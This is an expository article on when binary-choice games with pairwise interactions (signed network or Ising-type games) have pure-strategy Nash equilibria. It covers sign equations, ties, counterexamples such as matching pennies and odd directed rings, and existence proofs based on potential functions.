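# When binary-choice games with pairwise interactions have pure-strategy Nash equilibria

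## The game and its system of sign equations

In a binary-choice game with pairwise interactions, every player picks one of two options, and each player's payoff is a sum of terms. One term reflects the player's own leaning, and every other player contributes a term that depends only on what the two of them choose. Social scientists use such games to model decisions like getting vaccinated, joining a boycott or wearing a helmet on the ice, where people care about what particular others do, whether they want to match their friends or do the opposite of their rivals.

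The usual prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities (a mixed equilibrium). His theorem does not guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which every player simply picks an option. Some binary-choice games have no pure equilibrium, some have exactly one, and some have a great many.

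### From payoffs to equations

Number the players from 1 to N and label the two options +1 and −1. Player i's choice is s_i, and a profile is a list of choices, one for each player. Player i has a bias h_i, which is positive for a leaning towards +1 and negative for a leaning towards −1. For every other player j there is a weight J_ij, which measures how strongly j's choice affects i. A positive weight rewards i for matching j, and a negative weight rewards i for differing from j. The payoff is

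u_i = s_i (h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j).

Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, study the game in this form and represent the weights as arrows in a network. J_ij and J_ji are separate numbers and may have opposite signs. For example, a boy may want to copy his older sister while she wants to be different from him.

The expression in brackets is player i's field, f_i. It contains the bias and everyone else's choices but not player i's own choice. Choosing +1 therefore pays f_i and choosing −1 pays −f_i, a difference of 2f_i. The best response, meaning the choice that pays most given what the others do, is +1 when the field is positive and −1 when it is negative. In a pure equilibrium all players are at a best response simultaneously, so if no field happens to be zero, the profile solves

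s_i = sign(h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j) for i = 1, …, N.

This is a system of N equations in N unknowns, but the usual intuition from linear algebra doesn't apply because each unknown can only be +1 or −1 and the sign function discards magnitude.

The sums leave out j = i, or equivalently set J_ii to zero. Galam and Walliser (2009), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, point out that a self-influence term adds only a constant to the payoff, because s_i times s_i is always 1. It therefore cannot affect anyone's best response. But if the term were included inside the sign function, a large enough positive J_ii for every player would make every profile solve the equations, regardless of the players' preferences.

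For example, suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to go to a party (+1) or stay at home (−1). Each likes to do what the other does, with weight 2. Ann leans towards going, with bias 1, and Ben leans towards staying at home, with bias −1. Ann's field is 1 + 2s_Ben and Ben's is −1 + 2s_Ann.

| Ann, Ben | Ann's field | Ben's field | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3 | 1 | 3, 1 | yes |
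| +1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1, −1 | no |
| −1, +1 | 3 | −3 | −3, −3 | no |
| −1, −1 | −1 | −3 | 1, 3 | yes |

There are two equilibria, and Ann and Ben disagree about which is better. If both weights are cut to 0.5, the biases outweigh the players' influence on each other, and the only equilibrium is for Ann to go and Ben to stay at home. If instead Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is −2, so that he wants to avoid her, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, because Ann always prefers to match Ben's choice and Ben always prefers the opposite of hers. This is a lopsided version of matching pennies.

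Galam and Walliser went through all the two-player cases, and their answer is complete when there are no ties. If either player's bias is larger in absolute value than the weight they put on the other player, there is exactly one pure equilibrium, because that player's choice is fixed and the other responds to it. If both players' weights are larger in absolute value than their biases, there are two pure equilibria when the weights have the same sign and none when the signs differ.

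### Why pairwise payoffs always reduce to this form

The payoff formula can represent any game with two options and pairwise payoffs, at least as far as equilibria are concerned.

Take what player i receives from player j. There are four combinations of choices and so four numbers. Write p(+,−) for the amount when i chooses +1 and j chooses −1, and likewise for the other three. Four coefficients are enough to reproduce any four such numbers:

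p = a + b s_i + c s_j + d s_i s_j,

with

a = [p(+,+) + p(+,−) + p(−,+) + p(−,−)] / 4

b = [p(+,+) + p(+,−) − p(−,+) − p(−,−)] / 4

c = [p(+,+) − p(+,−) + p(−,+) − p(−,−)] / 4

d = [p(+,+) − p(+,−) − p(−,+) + p(−,−)] / 4.

When player i switches, the a and c terms don't change, because neither contains s_i. They can affect player i's payoff but not which option is better. Dropping them and summing over all j leaves s_i times (the sum of the b coefficients plus the sum of d s_j). So h_i is the sum of the b coefficients, and J_ij is the d coefficient for the pair. Any payoff that player i gets from an option regardless of what the others choose also goes into h_i.

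Irfan and Ortiz (2013), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, proved this equivalence for polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player encounters. They use a threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. Conversely, splitting h_i equally among the N − 1 encounters turns the sign game into a polymatrix game. Irfan and Ortiz add that the equivalence carries over to mixed equilibria, since a player's gain from switching is the same in both versions whatever the others do.

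In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose to go after a deer (coded +1) or a rabbit (coded −1). Galam and Walliser set the payoffs at 7 for each hunter if they share a deer, 1 for hunting a rabbit whatever the other hunter does, and −1 for going after the deer alone, since that hunter starves.

| Own choice | Other hunts deer (+1) | Other hunts rabbit (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (+1) | 7 | −1 |
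| Rabbit (−1) | 1 | 1 |

The formulas give a = 2, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 2, so each hunter's payoff is 2 + s_i + 2s_j + 2s_i s_j, which equals 7, −1, 1 and 1 for the four combinations of choices. The bias is 1, the weight is 2 and the field is 1 + 2s_j, which equals 3 if the other hunts deer and −1 if the other hunts rabbit. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hunt deer, and also for both to hunt rabbit.

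The discarded terms still affect how well the players do. In Galam and Walliser's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With defection as +1, player i's payoff is 3 + s_i − 2s_j. The weight is zero and the field is always 1, so both players defect. Dropping the 3 and the −2s_j leaves a payoff of s_i, so mutual defection pays 1 each, mutual cooperation pays −1 each, and the dilemma disappears. Results about whether an equilibrium exists carry over between a pairwise game and its reduced form, but results about whether an equilibrium is good for the players do not.

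The pairwise form rules out payoffs that depend on three or more choices jointly. For example, a player might want to go out exactly when two friends make the same choice as each other. The player's field would then have to be positive when the friends play (+1, +1) and when they play (−1, −1). Those two fields add up to 2h_i, so h_i would have to be positive. The field would also have to be negative for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and those two fields also add up to 2h_i, so h_i would have to be negative as well, which is impossible. The restriction does make the game much shorter to describe. With ten players, a general description of one player's incentives needs a number for each of the 512 combinations of the others' choices, while the pairwise description needs one bias and nine weights.

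### Ties

The discussion so far has covered only nonzero fields. When f_i = 0, both options give player i the same payoff, so both are best responses. An equation that fixes the value of sign(0) allows only one of them, which sometimes excludes the game's only equilibrium.

Consider three players. Player 1 has no bias and nobody influences her, so f_1 = 0 always. The other two have fields

f_2 = 2 − 2s_1 + s_3 and f_3 = −s_2.

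If player 1 chooses −1, then f_2 = 4 + s_3, which is positive whatever player 3 chooses. Player 2 therefore chooses +1, so f_3 = −1 and player 3 chooses −1. Player 1 is indifferent, so (−1, +1, −1) is a pure equilibrium. If player 1 chooses +1, then f_2 = s_3, so player 2 wants to match player 3 while player 3 wants to differ from player 2, and no pair of choices satisfies both. Many textbooks and programs set sign(0) = +1. Under that convention, the first equation forces s_1 = +1, and the system has no solution even though the game has an equilibrium.

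Setting sign(0) = −1 instead would give this game's sign equations a solution, but no fixed convention works for every game. If f_2 were 2 + 2s_1 + s_3, an equilibrium would exist only with s_1 = +1, which sign(0) = −1 rules out. A six-player game made up of these two three-player games, with no interaction between them, has a pure equilibrium, but its sign equations have no solution under either convention.

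Inequalities avoid this problem. A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when s_i f_i ≥ 0 for every i, which is how *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) defines the equilibria of the same game. Any solution of the sign equations, under any convention, satisfies these inequalities and is therefore an equilibrium, but some equilibria may not solve the equations.

How often ties matter depends on the weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never produce a tie. With weights of +1 and −1 and no biases, a player with an even number of influences will see ties regularly, and a player with an odd number never will. Adding a tiny bias to break a tie can destroy an equilibrium. In the three-player game, a bias of −0.001 for player 1 leaves the equilibrium in place, but a bias of +0.001 destroys it.

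Equilibria that involve a tie are also less stable. Vanelli and colleagues call an equilibrium strict when every player has a single best response, which means s_i f_i > 0 for all i. In a non-strict equilibrium, an indifferent player can switch without lowering their payoff, and the switch may give another player a reason to move. In one of their two-player examples, player 2 is indifferent and player 1 wants to match player 2. Both (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) are equilibria, but player 2 can keep switching between the two options forever, with player 1 following.

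### The same equations in physics, neural networks and economics

Physicists know the system from the Ising model of a magnet, whose atoms carry spins that point up (+1) or down (−1). Each spin is subject to a local field f_i, which combines an external field with the influence of the other spins, and its energy is −s_i f_i. At zero temperature, a configuration is stable when no spin can lower its energy by flipping. If spins are players and energy is minus the payoff, this is the equilibrium condition. An equilibrium need not have the lowest total energy. In the stag hunt above, the total energy is −4 when both hunt deer and 0 when both hunt rabbit, but a single flip from both-rabbit raises it to 2, so both-rabbit is an equilibrium too. *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025), a review of such models, is therefore too narrow in identifying equilibrium with the configuration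 of minimum energy. Physical couplings are also normally equal in both directions, which is why a total energy exists, whereas one person can influence another more than they are influenced in return. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, took a standard model of a spin glass, a magnet with random couplings of both signs, and let J_ij differ from J_ji. Their players learn from past rewards, and when they learn without noise, the resting points are solutions of the sign equations with all biases at zero. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) treats that game as a simple model of a complex economy.

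In neural-network theory, the equations describe memories. In Hopfield's (1982) *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, each neuron is either silent (0) or firing (1). It switches on when its total input, Σ_j T_ij V_j, exceeds a threshold U_i, and off when the input is below it. Substituting V_j = (1 + s_j)/2 turns this into the game, with weights J_ij = T_ij/2 and bias h_i = ½Σ_j T_ij − U_i. Hopfield did not specify what happens when the input equals the threshold. If the neuron keeps its current state in that case, the stable states are exactly the profiles with s_i f_i ≥ 0 for every i. A network that starts near a stable state tends to settle into it, and so recovers a whole memory from part of it. Hopfield wanted many stable states so that the network could store many memories, but in economics, having many equilibria makes the prediction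 ambiguous.

In economics, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) began with hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Schelling listed several structures that payoffs might have, including "an additive function of what everyone else does", which is the pairwise case. He then considered only situations where the number of people choosing each option matters, not who they are. William Brock and Steven Durlauf later brought the ±1 choice with a private and a social term into econometrics, adding random private influences and letting people respond to what they expect others to choose.

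For any particular game, one can check all 2^N profiles, which is about a billion for 30 players and about 10^30 for 100. A useful condition would give the answer from the biases and weights with less work. Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2019), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs*, wrote down the payoff and the sign equations in the form used here before turning to quantal response equilibria, in which noise affects the players' choices. They named two easy cases. If everyone influences everyone with the same positive weight and nobody has a bias, the pure equilibria are everyone choosing +1 and everyone choosing −1. If the weights are symmetric, so that J_ij = J_ji, the game has a potential and therefore at least one pure equilibrium. Irfan and Ortiz had by then proved existence for some other classes. For arbitrary biases and weights, however, Leonidov and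 his co-authors wrote that the existence of a solution is "not guaranteed" and that the conditions for it are "not known", and they repeated the statement unchanged in *Ising Game on Graphs* (2021).

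## Explicit games with no solution

Matching pennies, a two-player game with no pure equilibrium, proves that existence is not guaranteed. Each player lays down a coin showing heads (+1) or tails (−1). Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The couplings are therefore J_12 = 1 and J_21 = −1. Neither player has a bias, so the fields are f_1 = s_2 and f_2 = −s_1.

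| s_1, s_2 | f_1 | f_2 | Payoffs | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | player 2 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1, 1 | player 1 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1, −1 | player 2 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 1 | −1, 1 | player 1 |

The losing player gains by switching. Each switch leads to the next row of the table, and the last row leads back to the first. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, both players toss their coins.

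### Two players

The two-player classification by Galam and Walliser also has a short proof, which works with or without ties.

If either player's bias is at least as large in absolute value as their weight, that player has a choice that is a best response to both of the other player's options. That choice and the other player's best response to it form a pure equilibrium.

Now suppose both weights are larger in absolute value than the biases. The biases can't change the sign of either field, so an equilibrium must satisfy

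s_1 = sign(J_12) s_2 and s_2 = sign(J_21) s_1.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives s_1 = sign(J_12 J_21) s_1. If the weights have the same sign, this holds for either value of s_1, so there are two equilibria. If they have opposite signs, the equation becomes s_1 = −s_1, which is impossible, so there is no equilibrium.

A two-player game therefore has no pure equilibrium exactly when J_12 J_21 < 0, |h_1| < |J_12| and |h_2| < |J_21|. In the version of Ann and Ben's party that has no pure equilibrium, raising Ann's bias from 1 to 2 makes it equal to her weight. Going is then a best response for her whatever Ben does, so there is a pure equilibrium in which she goes and he stays at home.

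Garnier-Brun and colleagues use a predator and its prey as an analogy for two players whose weights have opposite signs. In a larger game, the other players' choices affect such a pair in the same way as a bias, so they determine whether the pair prevents an equilibrium. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) describes three drivers who each choose between two roads. The first driver wants to avoid the second, the second wants to follow the first, and neither cares what the third does. These two are playing matching pennies, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Adding more drivers whom the pair ignores extends the example to any number of players.

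If the conformist in the pair also has conformist friends, however, they can keep the conformist from switching to match the rebel. Suppose a rebel has field −s_c, where s_c is the conformist's choice. The conformist gives a weight of 1 to the rebel and to each of two friends, and both friends copy the conformist. The game then has an equilibrium in which the conformist and both friends choose +1 and the rebel chooses −1, since the conformist's field is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Without the friends, the conformist and the rebel play matching pennies. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, give a similar example with five conformists and one rebel. Their game has a pure equilibrium, and still has one after a link between two conformists is deleted, but has none after a second such link is deleted.

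### Directed rings

Matching pennies is the shortest example of a directed ring, in which each player responds only to the one before and player 1 responds to player N. Write J_i for the weight that player i puts on their predecessor. Without biases, an equilibrium must satisfy s_i = sign(J_i) s_{i−1} for every player. Starting from player 1's choice and following these equations around the ring gives

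s_1 = sign(J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_N) s_1.

If the product of the weights is positive, either value of s_1 works, and the ring has exactly two pure equilibria, each obtained from the other by switching every player's choice. If the product is negative, it has none.

With biases, the game still has no equilibrium as long as every player's bias is smaller in absolute value than their weight. A single player with a larger or equal bias restores an equilibrium, because that player has a choice that is always a best response. If that player makes this choice and each player after them around the ring responds to the one before, no one has a reason to change.

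For example, suppose three housemates each go to the gym in the morning (+1) or the evening (−1). The second wants to avoid the first, the third wants to avoid the second, and the first wants to avoid the third. All three weights are −1, so their product is −1. Vanelli and colleagues use this game to show that an equilibrium can fail to exist even if everyone wants to differ from others. The equations are

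s_1 = −s_3, s_2 = −s_1 and s_3 = −s_2,

which together imply s_1 = −s_1. There are only two times of day, so at least two of the housemates go at the same time, and one of those two is trying to avoid the other.

If they start with the profile (+1, −1, +1), only the first housemate gains by switching. After she moves to the evening, she clashes with the second, who moves to the morning and clashes with the third. The third then moves to the evening and clashes with the first again. After these three switches every choice is reversed, and after six the housemates are back where they started. Ruet (2015), in *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks*, cites a general result of this kind for networks of on/off components, which biologists use to model genes that activate or suppress one another. A network that is a single cycle has two fixed points if the product of its signs is positive.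 If the product is negative, there is no fixed point, only one repeating loop that the network can't leave if its components change one at a time.

Nobody in the housemates' game is a conformist, and their preferences are identical apart from whom they want to avoid, so having similar players doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. An even number of housemates, such as four, can reach an equilibrium by alternating morning and evening around the ring, but an odd number cannot.

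Public goods games can also lack a pure equilibrium. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2021) study a game in which each player can produce something, such as open-source software, that certain others can use for free. In the simplest version, players produce the good exactly when nobody whose good they can use is producing it. If player i can use the goods of d others, and producing is +1 and not producing is −1, then i's choice is the sign of −(d − 1) − Σ_j s_j, summed over those d players. In a directed ring d is 1, so this is the housemates' game again, and Papadimitriou and Peng give rings of odd length as their example of a game without a pure equilibrium. If access to goods is always mutual, a pure equilibrium always exists.

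A negative cycle is a ring whose weights have a negative product. Every game without a pure equilibrium contains a negative cycle, but many games that contain one still have a pure equilibrium, such as the earlier game of the conformist with two friends and a rebel.

### Antisymmetric weights

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, Chan and Galla (2026) note that this is true of any pair with J_ij = −J_ji, apart from constants that don't affect incentives. If every pair satisfies this condition and there are no biases, the argument extends to any number of players.

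The players' payoffs sum to zero in every profile, because each pair contributes (J_ij + J_ji) s_i s_j, which is zero. In a pure equilibrium, every player's payoff, s_i f_i, must be at least zero. Since the payoffs sum to zero, each one must then be exactly zero. A pure equilibrium can therefore exist only if every player is indifferent between the two options.

In an antisymmetric game with no biases, a pure equilibrium requires every player's weights, each with a plus or minus sign in front, to sum to zero. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution do this with probability zero, so almost every such game with at least two players has no pure equilibrium.

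Here is an example with three players:

f_1 = s_2 − 3s_3, f_2 = −s_1 + 2s_3 and f_3 = 3s_1 − 2s_2.

Reversing all three choices leaves the payoffs unchanged, so four profiles cover all eight.

| Profile | Payoffs | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | −2, 1, 1 | player 1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 4, −3, −1 | players 2 and 3 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −4, −1, 5 | players 1 and 2 |
| −1, +1, +1 | 2, 3, −5 | player 3 |

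If the weights 1, 2 and 3 were all 1, every player would have a field of zero at the profile (+1, +1, +1), which would therefore be an equilibrium. With three players, every field can be zero only when all the weights are equal in absolute value. If a weight of +1 or −1 connects every pair, a game with an even number of players has no pure equilibrium, because each field is the sum of an odd number of ones and minus ones and can't be zero.

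Candogan and colleagues proved a more general version of the result. They call a game harmonic if, in every profile, the amounts that players would gain or lose by switching alone add up to zero. (With more than two options, the sum includes every possible switch.) In any pure equilibrium of a harmonic game, all players are indifferent among all their options, and almost all harmonic games have no pure equilibrium. A binary-choice game with pairwise interactions is harmonic exactly when its weights are antisymmetric and it has no biases. But these games form a lower-dimensional subset of all harmonic games. With three players, the family of harmonic games has five dimensions, ignoring payoff terms that don't affect incentives, and the subset has three. A result about almost all harmonic games could therefore fail for this subset, so the argument about cancelling weights is also needed.

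Sufficiently small changes to the biases and weights do not create a pure equilibrium. In each row of the table, some player has a payoff of −2 or lower. If every player gets a bias smaller than 2 in absolute value, each payoff changes by less than 2, so that player still has a negative payoff and gains by switching. More generally, any game without a pure equilibrium has finitely many profiles, and in each one some player strictly gains by switching and still gains after sufficiently small changes to the biases and weights. So if a random game's biases and weights have a positive probability of falling near any given combination of values, there is a positive probability that the game has no pure equilibrium.

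Any theorem that guarantees a pure equilibrium therefore needs a condition that excludes these games. Counterexamples don't show how often that condition fails. In a two-player game without biases, if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, half of these games have no pure equilibrium. The share approaches zero as weights with opposite signs become rarer.

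### The symmetric triangle

Now suppose each of the three housemates wants to avoid both of the others, with all weights equal to −1. The weights are symmetric, and player i's field is minus the sum of the other two choices. Two of the three must still go to the gym at the same time, so they can't all get what they want. Physicists call this frustration. This time, however, six of the eight profiles are equilibria.

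| Profile | Who gains by switching in the ring | Payoffs in the triangle | Equilibrium in the triangle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | everyone | −2, −2, −2 | no |
| −1, −1, −1 | everyone | −2, −2, −2 | no |
| +1, −1, +1 | player 1 | 0, 2, 0 | yes |
| −1, −1, +1 | player 2 | 0, 0, 2 | yes |
| −1, +1, +1 | player 3 | 2, 0, 0 | yes |
| −1, +1, −1 | player 1 | 0, 2, 0 | yes |
| +1, +1, −1 | player 2 | 0, 0, 2 | yes |
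| +1, −1, −1 | player 3 | 2, 0, 0 | yes |

In each equilibrium, one housemate has the gym to herself and the other two share it. Each of those two matches one person and differs from the other whichever time she chooses, so she is indifferent. The last six rows are the loop the housemates followed in the ring, where each step made the person who switched better off. In the triangle, switching makes no difference to her.

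An equilibrium exists here because symmetric weights give the game a potential, but these six equilibria depend on exact symmetry. Suppose each housemate puts a weight of −1 on the one before her and −w on the one after, with w between 0 and 1. The game is the ring when w = 0 and the triangle when w = 1. For any w below 1, the predecessor's influence is stronger and determines the sign of the field, so the housemates have the same best responses as in the ring and there is no pure equilibrium.

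Any set of weights can be split into a symmetric part, (J_ij + J_ji)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J_ij − J_ji)/2. Garnier-Brun and colleagues generate their random weights by mixing a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix. Candogan and colleagues show how to split any finite game into a part with a potential, a harmonic part, and payoff terms that don't affect incentives. In a binary-choice game with pairwise interactions, the biases and symmetric weights form the part with a potential, and the antisymmetric weights form the harmonic part. The three-player ring mixes the symmetric and antisymmetric parts equally. Its symmetric part is the triangle with weights of −1/2, which has six pure equilibria. The pure equilibria of its antisymmetric part are the other two profiles, everyone choosing +1 and everyone choosing −1. The ring itself has no pure equilibrium, so a game can lack one even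 when both of its parts have one.

The triangle is sensitive to asymmetry because two of the three players are indifferent at every equilibrium. If the symmetric weights have different sizes, say −1 between players 1 and 2, −2 between players 2 and 3, and −3 between players 1 and 3, then players 1 and 2, who have the weakest link, can make the same choice. In the profile (+1, +1, −1), the payoffs are 2, 1 and 5, so all three players strictly prefer their choices. Changes to the weights that shift each field by less than 1 preserve this equilibrium, whether or not the new weights are symmetric.

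## Proof from a potential function

In the triangle, where each housemate wants to avoid the other two, a housemate gains by switching times exactly when the switch raises the number of pairs who go to the gym at different times. This number is zero when all three go together and two in the other six profiles. It can't exceed two, so those six profiles are all pure equilibria. The same reasoning proves that every game with symmetric weights and finitely many players has a pure equilibrium, whatever the biases. It also applies to many games in which J_ij and J_ji differ.

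### Potential games

Robert Rosenthal used this kind of proof in *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973). His players choose among resources, such as roads, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal found a function of the strategy profile that changes by the same amount as a player's cost whenever that player alone changes strategy. A profile that minimises this function is therefore a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

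Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned the idea into a general definition in *Potential Games* (1996). Suppose that profiles x and y differ only in player i's choice. If the stated condition holds for every player and every such pair of profiles, a function V of the profile is

- an exact potential when V(y) − V(x) = u_i(y) − u_i(x);
- a weighted potential when V(y) − V(x) = w_i [u_i(y) − u_i(x)], where w_i is a fixed positive number for player i;
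- an ordinal potential when V(y) > V(x) exactly if u_i(y) > u_i(x).

An exact potential is a weighted potential with every w_i equal to 1, and every weighted potential is also ordinal.

Any potential function V guarantees a pure equilibrium in a finite game. Some profile maximizes V, and no player can gain by switching from it, because a profitable switch would raise V above its maximum.

The players can also reach an equilibrium without anyone calculating V. Suppose they switch one at a time, and only when they gain by it. Every switch raises V, so no profile can occur twice. Since N players have only 2^N profiles, the switching must end at a profile where nobody gains by switching, although the number of switches can grow exponentially with N. The argument fails if players switch simultaneously. For example, if Ann is at the party, Ben is at home, and each wants to join the other, they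 will keep swapping places forever if both move at once.

### Symmetric weights

When J_ij = J_ji for every pair, the binary-choice game has the exact potential

V = Σ_i h_i s_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j.

The factor of ½ is there because the double sum counts each pair twice. To check the formula, collect the terms that contain s_i:

h_i s_i + ½ Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j + ½ Σ_j J_ji s_j s_i.

With symmetric weights the two sums are equal, so these terms add up to s_i (h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j) = s_i f_i, which is player i's payoff. When player i switches, s_i changes sign and f_i stays the same, so the payoff changes by −2 s_i f_i. The rest of V does not depend on player i's choice, so V changes by the same amount.

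Ann has a bias of 1, Ben has a bias of −1, and both weights are 2, so the formula gives V = s_Ann − s_Ben + 2 s_Ann s_Ben.

| Ann, Ben | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | V |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −3, −3 | −4 |
| −1, −1 | 1, 3 | 2 |

If Ben is at the party without Ann, she can join him and raise her payoff from −3 to 3. V rises by the same 6, from −4 to 2. If he goes home instead, his payoff and V each rise by 6. Each switch leads to one of the two equilibria.

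A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when no single player can raise V by switching. A profile with the largest V is therefore always an equilibrium, and others may be too. Without biases, reversing every choice leaves V unchanged, so the game has at least two pure equilibria.

Researchers in other fields have used the same proof. Hopfield defined an energy for his neural network that never increases when one neuron updates, if the connections are symmetric. With the neurons' states written as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, and the thresholds included, this energy is −V/2 plus a constant. The network therefore settles into a stable state for the same reason that players who switch one at a time reach an equilibrium. In physics, −V is the energy of an Ising magnet.

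Graph theorists had a version of this proof before Rosenthal. An unfriendly partition splits the vertices of a graph into two groups so that every vertex has at least as many neighbours in the other group as in its own. If the vertices are players, the groups are +1 and −1, and linked players have weights of −1 on each other, an unfriendly partition is a pure equilibrium. László Lovász proved in 1966 that every finite graph has one, as *Structural and computational aspects of majority coloring games* (Chawda, Nanoti and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The proof is to choose a partition with the most links between the groups. In these games, V equals twice the number of links between the groups minus the total number of links, so this partition also maximises V.

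### Indifferent players

A player whose field is zero can switch without changing V. The game has an equilibrium even with such ties, but the sign equations might then have no solution.

Selecting a profile with the most +1s among those that maximize V solves this problem. If a player in that profile had a field of zero and chose −1, switching to +1 would keep V the same and add another +1, contradicting the selection. Every indifferent player must therefore choose +1, so the profile solves the equations with sign(0) = +1. Selecting a profile with the most −1s instead gives a solution with sign(0) = −1. So when weights are symmetric, the sign equations have a solution under either convention. The earlier three-player game, whose only equilibrium did not solve the equations with sign(0) = +1, had asymmetric weights.

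We can show by the same two criteria that sequential updating with sign(0) = +1 stops. Each switch either raises V, or leaves V unchanged and adds a +1, so the players never return to an earlier profile.

If indifferent players may switch, the switching may never stop. The housemates in the triangle can cycle through their six equilibria forever, with V equal to 1 throughout. A switch by an indifferent player can also turn an equilibrium into a profile that is not one. Suppose three players stand in a line and each wants to match their neighbours, with weights of 1. Player 1 has a bias of 2 and the others have none. The profile (+1, −1, −1) is an equilibrium with V = 2, and player 2 is indifferent because one neighbour plays +1 and the other plays −1. If player 2 switches to +1, V stays at 2, but player 3 now gains by switching to +1 too, which raises V to 4.

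Vanelli and colleagues proved that every game with symmetric weights has a set of pure equilibria that players can reach from any starting profile by switching to best responses one at a time. Once there, they can't leave the set through further switches of this kind. The set includes every profile that maximises V. In the example with three players in a line, it contains only (+1, +1, +1).

Symmetric weights do not guarantee an equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers their choice, and the triangle has none. Jain, Stephan and Tang (2026), in *Strictly Unfriendly k-Partitions*, study the stricter version of the graph problem, in which every vertex must have more neighbours in the other group than in its own. A vertex with two neighbours must then differ from both, so a ring has a strictly unfriendly partition exactly when its length is even. Jain and colleagues show that once some vertices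 have three neighbours, deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also solve many well-known problems for which nobody has found one. If every vertex has an odd number of neighbours, however, ties can't occur, so every unfriendly partition is strict.

### Why an exact potential requires symmetric weights

Vanelli and colleagues also proved the converse, that the game has no exact potential if J_ij and J_ji differ for even one pair. In their proof, two players make four switches that return them to their original choices, while everyone else's choices stay fixed.

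Suppose players i and j both start at −1. Let a be the part of i's field that does not come from j, and let b be the part of j's field that does not come from i.

| Switch | The other player's choice | Gain to the player who switches |
|---|---|---|
| i moves to +1 | s_j = −1 | 2(a − J_ij) |
| j moves to +1 | s_i = +1 | 2(b + J_ji) |
| i moves back to −1 | s_j = +1 | −2(a + J_ij) |
| j moves back to −1 | s_i = −1 | −2(b − J_ji) |

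The a and b terms cancel, and the four gains add up to 4(J_ji − J_ij). If the game has an exact potential V, each gain equals the change in V. V ends at its starting value, so the gains must add up to zero, and J_ij must equal J_ji.

In matching pennies, with J_12 = 1 and J_21 = −1, the sum is −8. In the opposite direction it is +8, because each of the four switches gains the player who makes it 2. This endless loop of profitable switches is an extreme way to fail the test, and a game can fail it and still have equilibria. If Ann and Ben have no biases, and she puts a weight of 2 on matching him while he puts a weight of 1 on matching her, the sum is ±4, but going together and staying at home together are both equilibria.

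Monderer and Shapley showed that, in general, a game has an exact potential if and only if the gains add up to zero around every four-step loop of this kind. The potential is unique up to an added constant, because any profile can be reached from any other by switching one player at a time, and the gain from each switch determines the change in V.

### Rescaled weights

Ann and Ben's unequal weights do no harm because doubling Ben's payoff makes them equal without affecting what he wants to do. In general, multiplying player i's whole payoff by a positive number w_i multiplies the field by w_i and leaves its sign unchanged. The rescaled game therefore has the same best responses and the same pure equilibria. If we can choose the numbers so that

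w_i J_ij = w_j J_ji for every pair,

then the rescaled weights are symmetric and a pure equilibrium exists. In terms of the original weights, the potential is

V = Σ_i w_i h_i s_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i J_ij s_i s_j.

When player i switches, V changes by w_i times player i's gain in payoff, so V is a weighted potential. If each player's payoffs are multiplied by that player's weight, the gains around the four-step loop sum to 4(w_j J_ji − w_i J_ij). This sum must be zero for every pair of players if the game has a weighted potential with those weights. A binary-choice game therefore has a weighted potential only if there are positive weights satisfying w_i J_ij = w_j J_ji for every pair.

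This covers some kinds of asymmetry. Suppose friendship is mutual, but people care about the share of their friends who make each choice, not the number. Someone with d_i friends then puts a weight of 1/d_i on each, so someone with two friends responds more strongly to each than someone with twenty does. Setting w_i = d_i makes all these weights 1. More generally, let J_ij = a_i S_ij b_j, where S_ij is symmetric, a_i > 0 measures how easily player i is swayed, and b_j > 0 measures how much player j sways others. Setting w_i = b_i/a_i gives the symmetric weights b_i S_ij b_j. A celebrity can therefore have a much greater effect on a fan than the fan has on the celebrity, as long as both want to match or both want to differ.

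There is a test for whether suitable numbers exist, with two parts.

1. For every pair, J_ij and J_ji have the same sign or are both zero.
2. Around every cycle of three or more players, the product of the weights is the same in both directions. For three players, J_12 J_23 J_31 = J_21 J_32 J_13.

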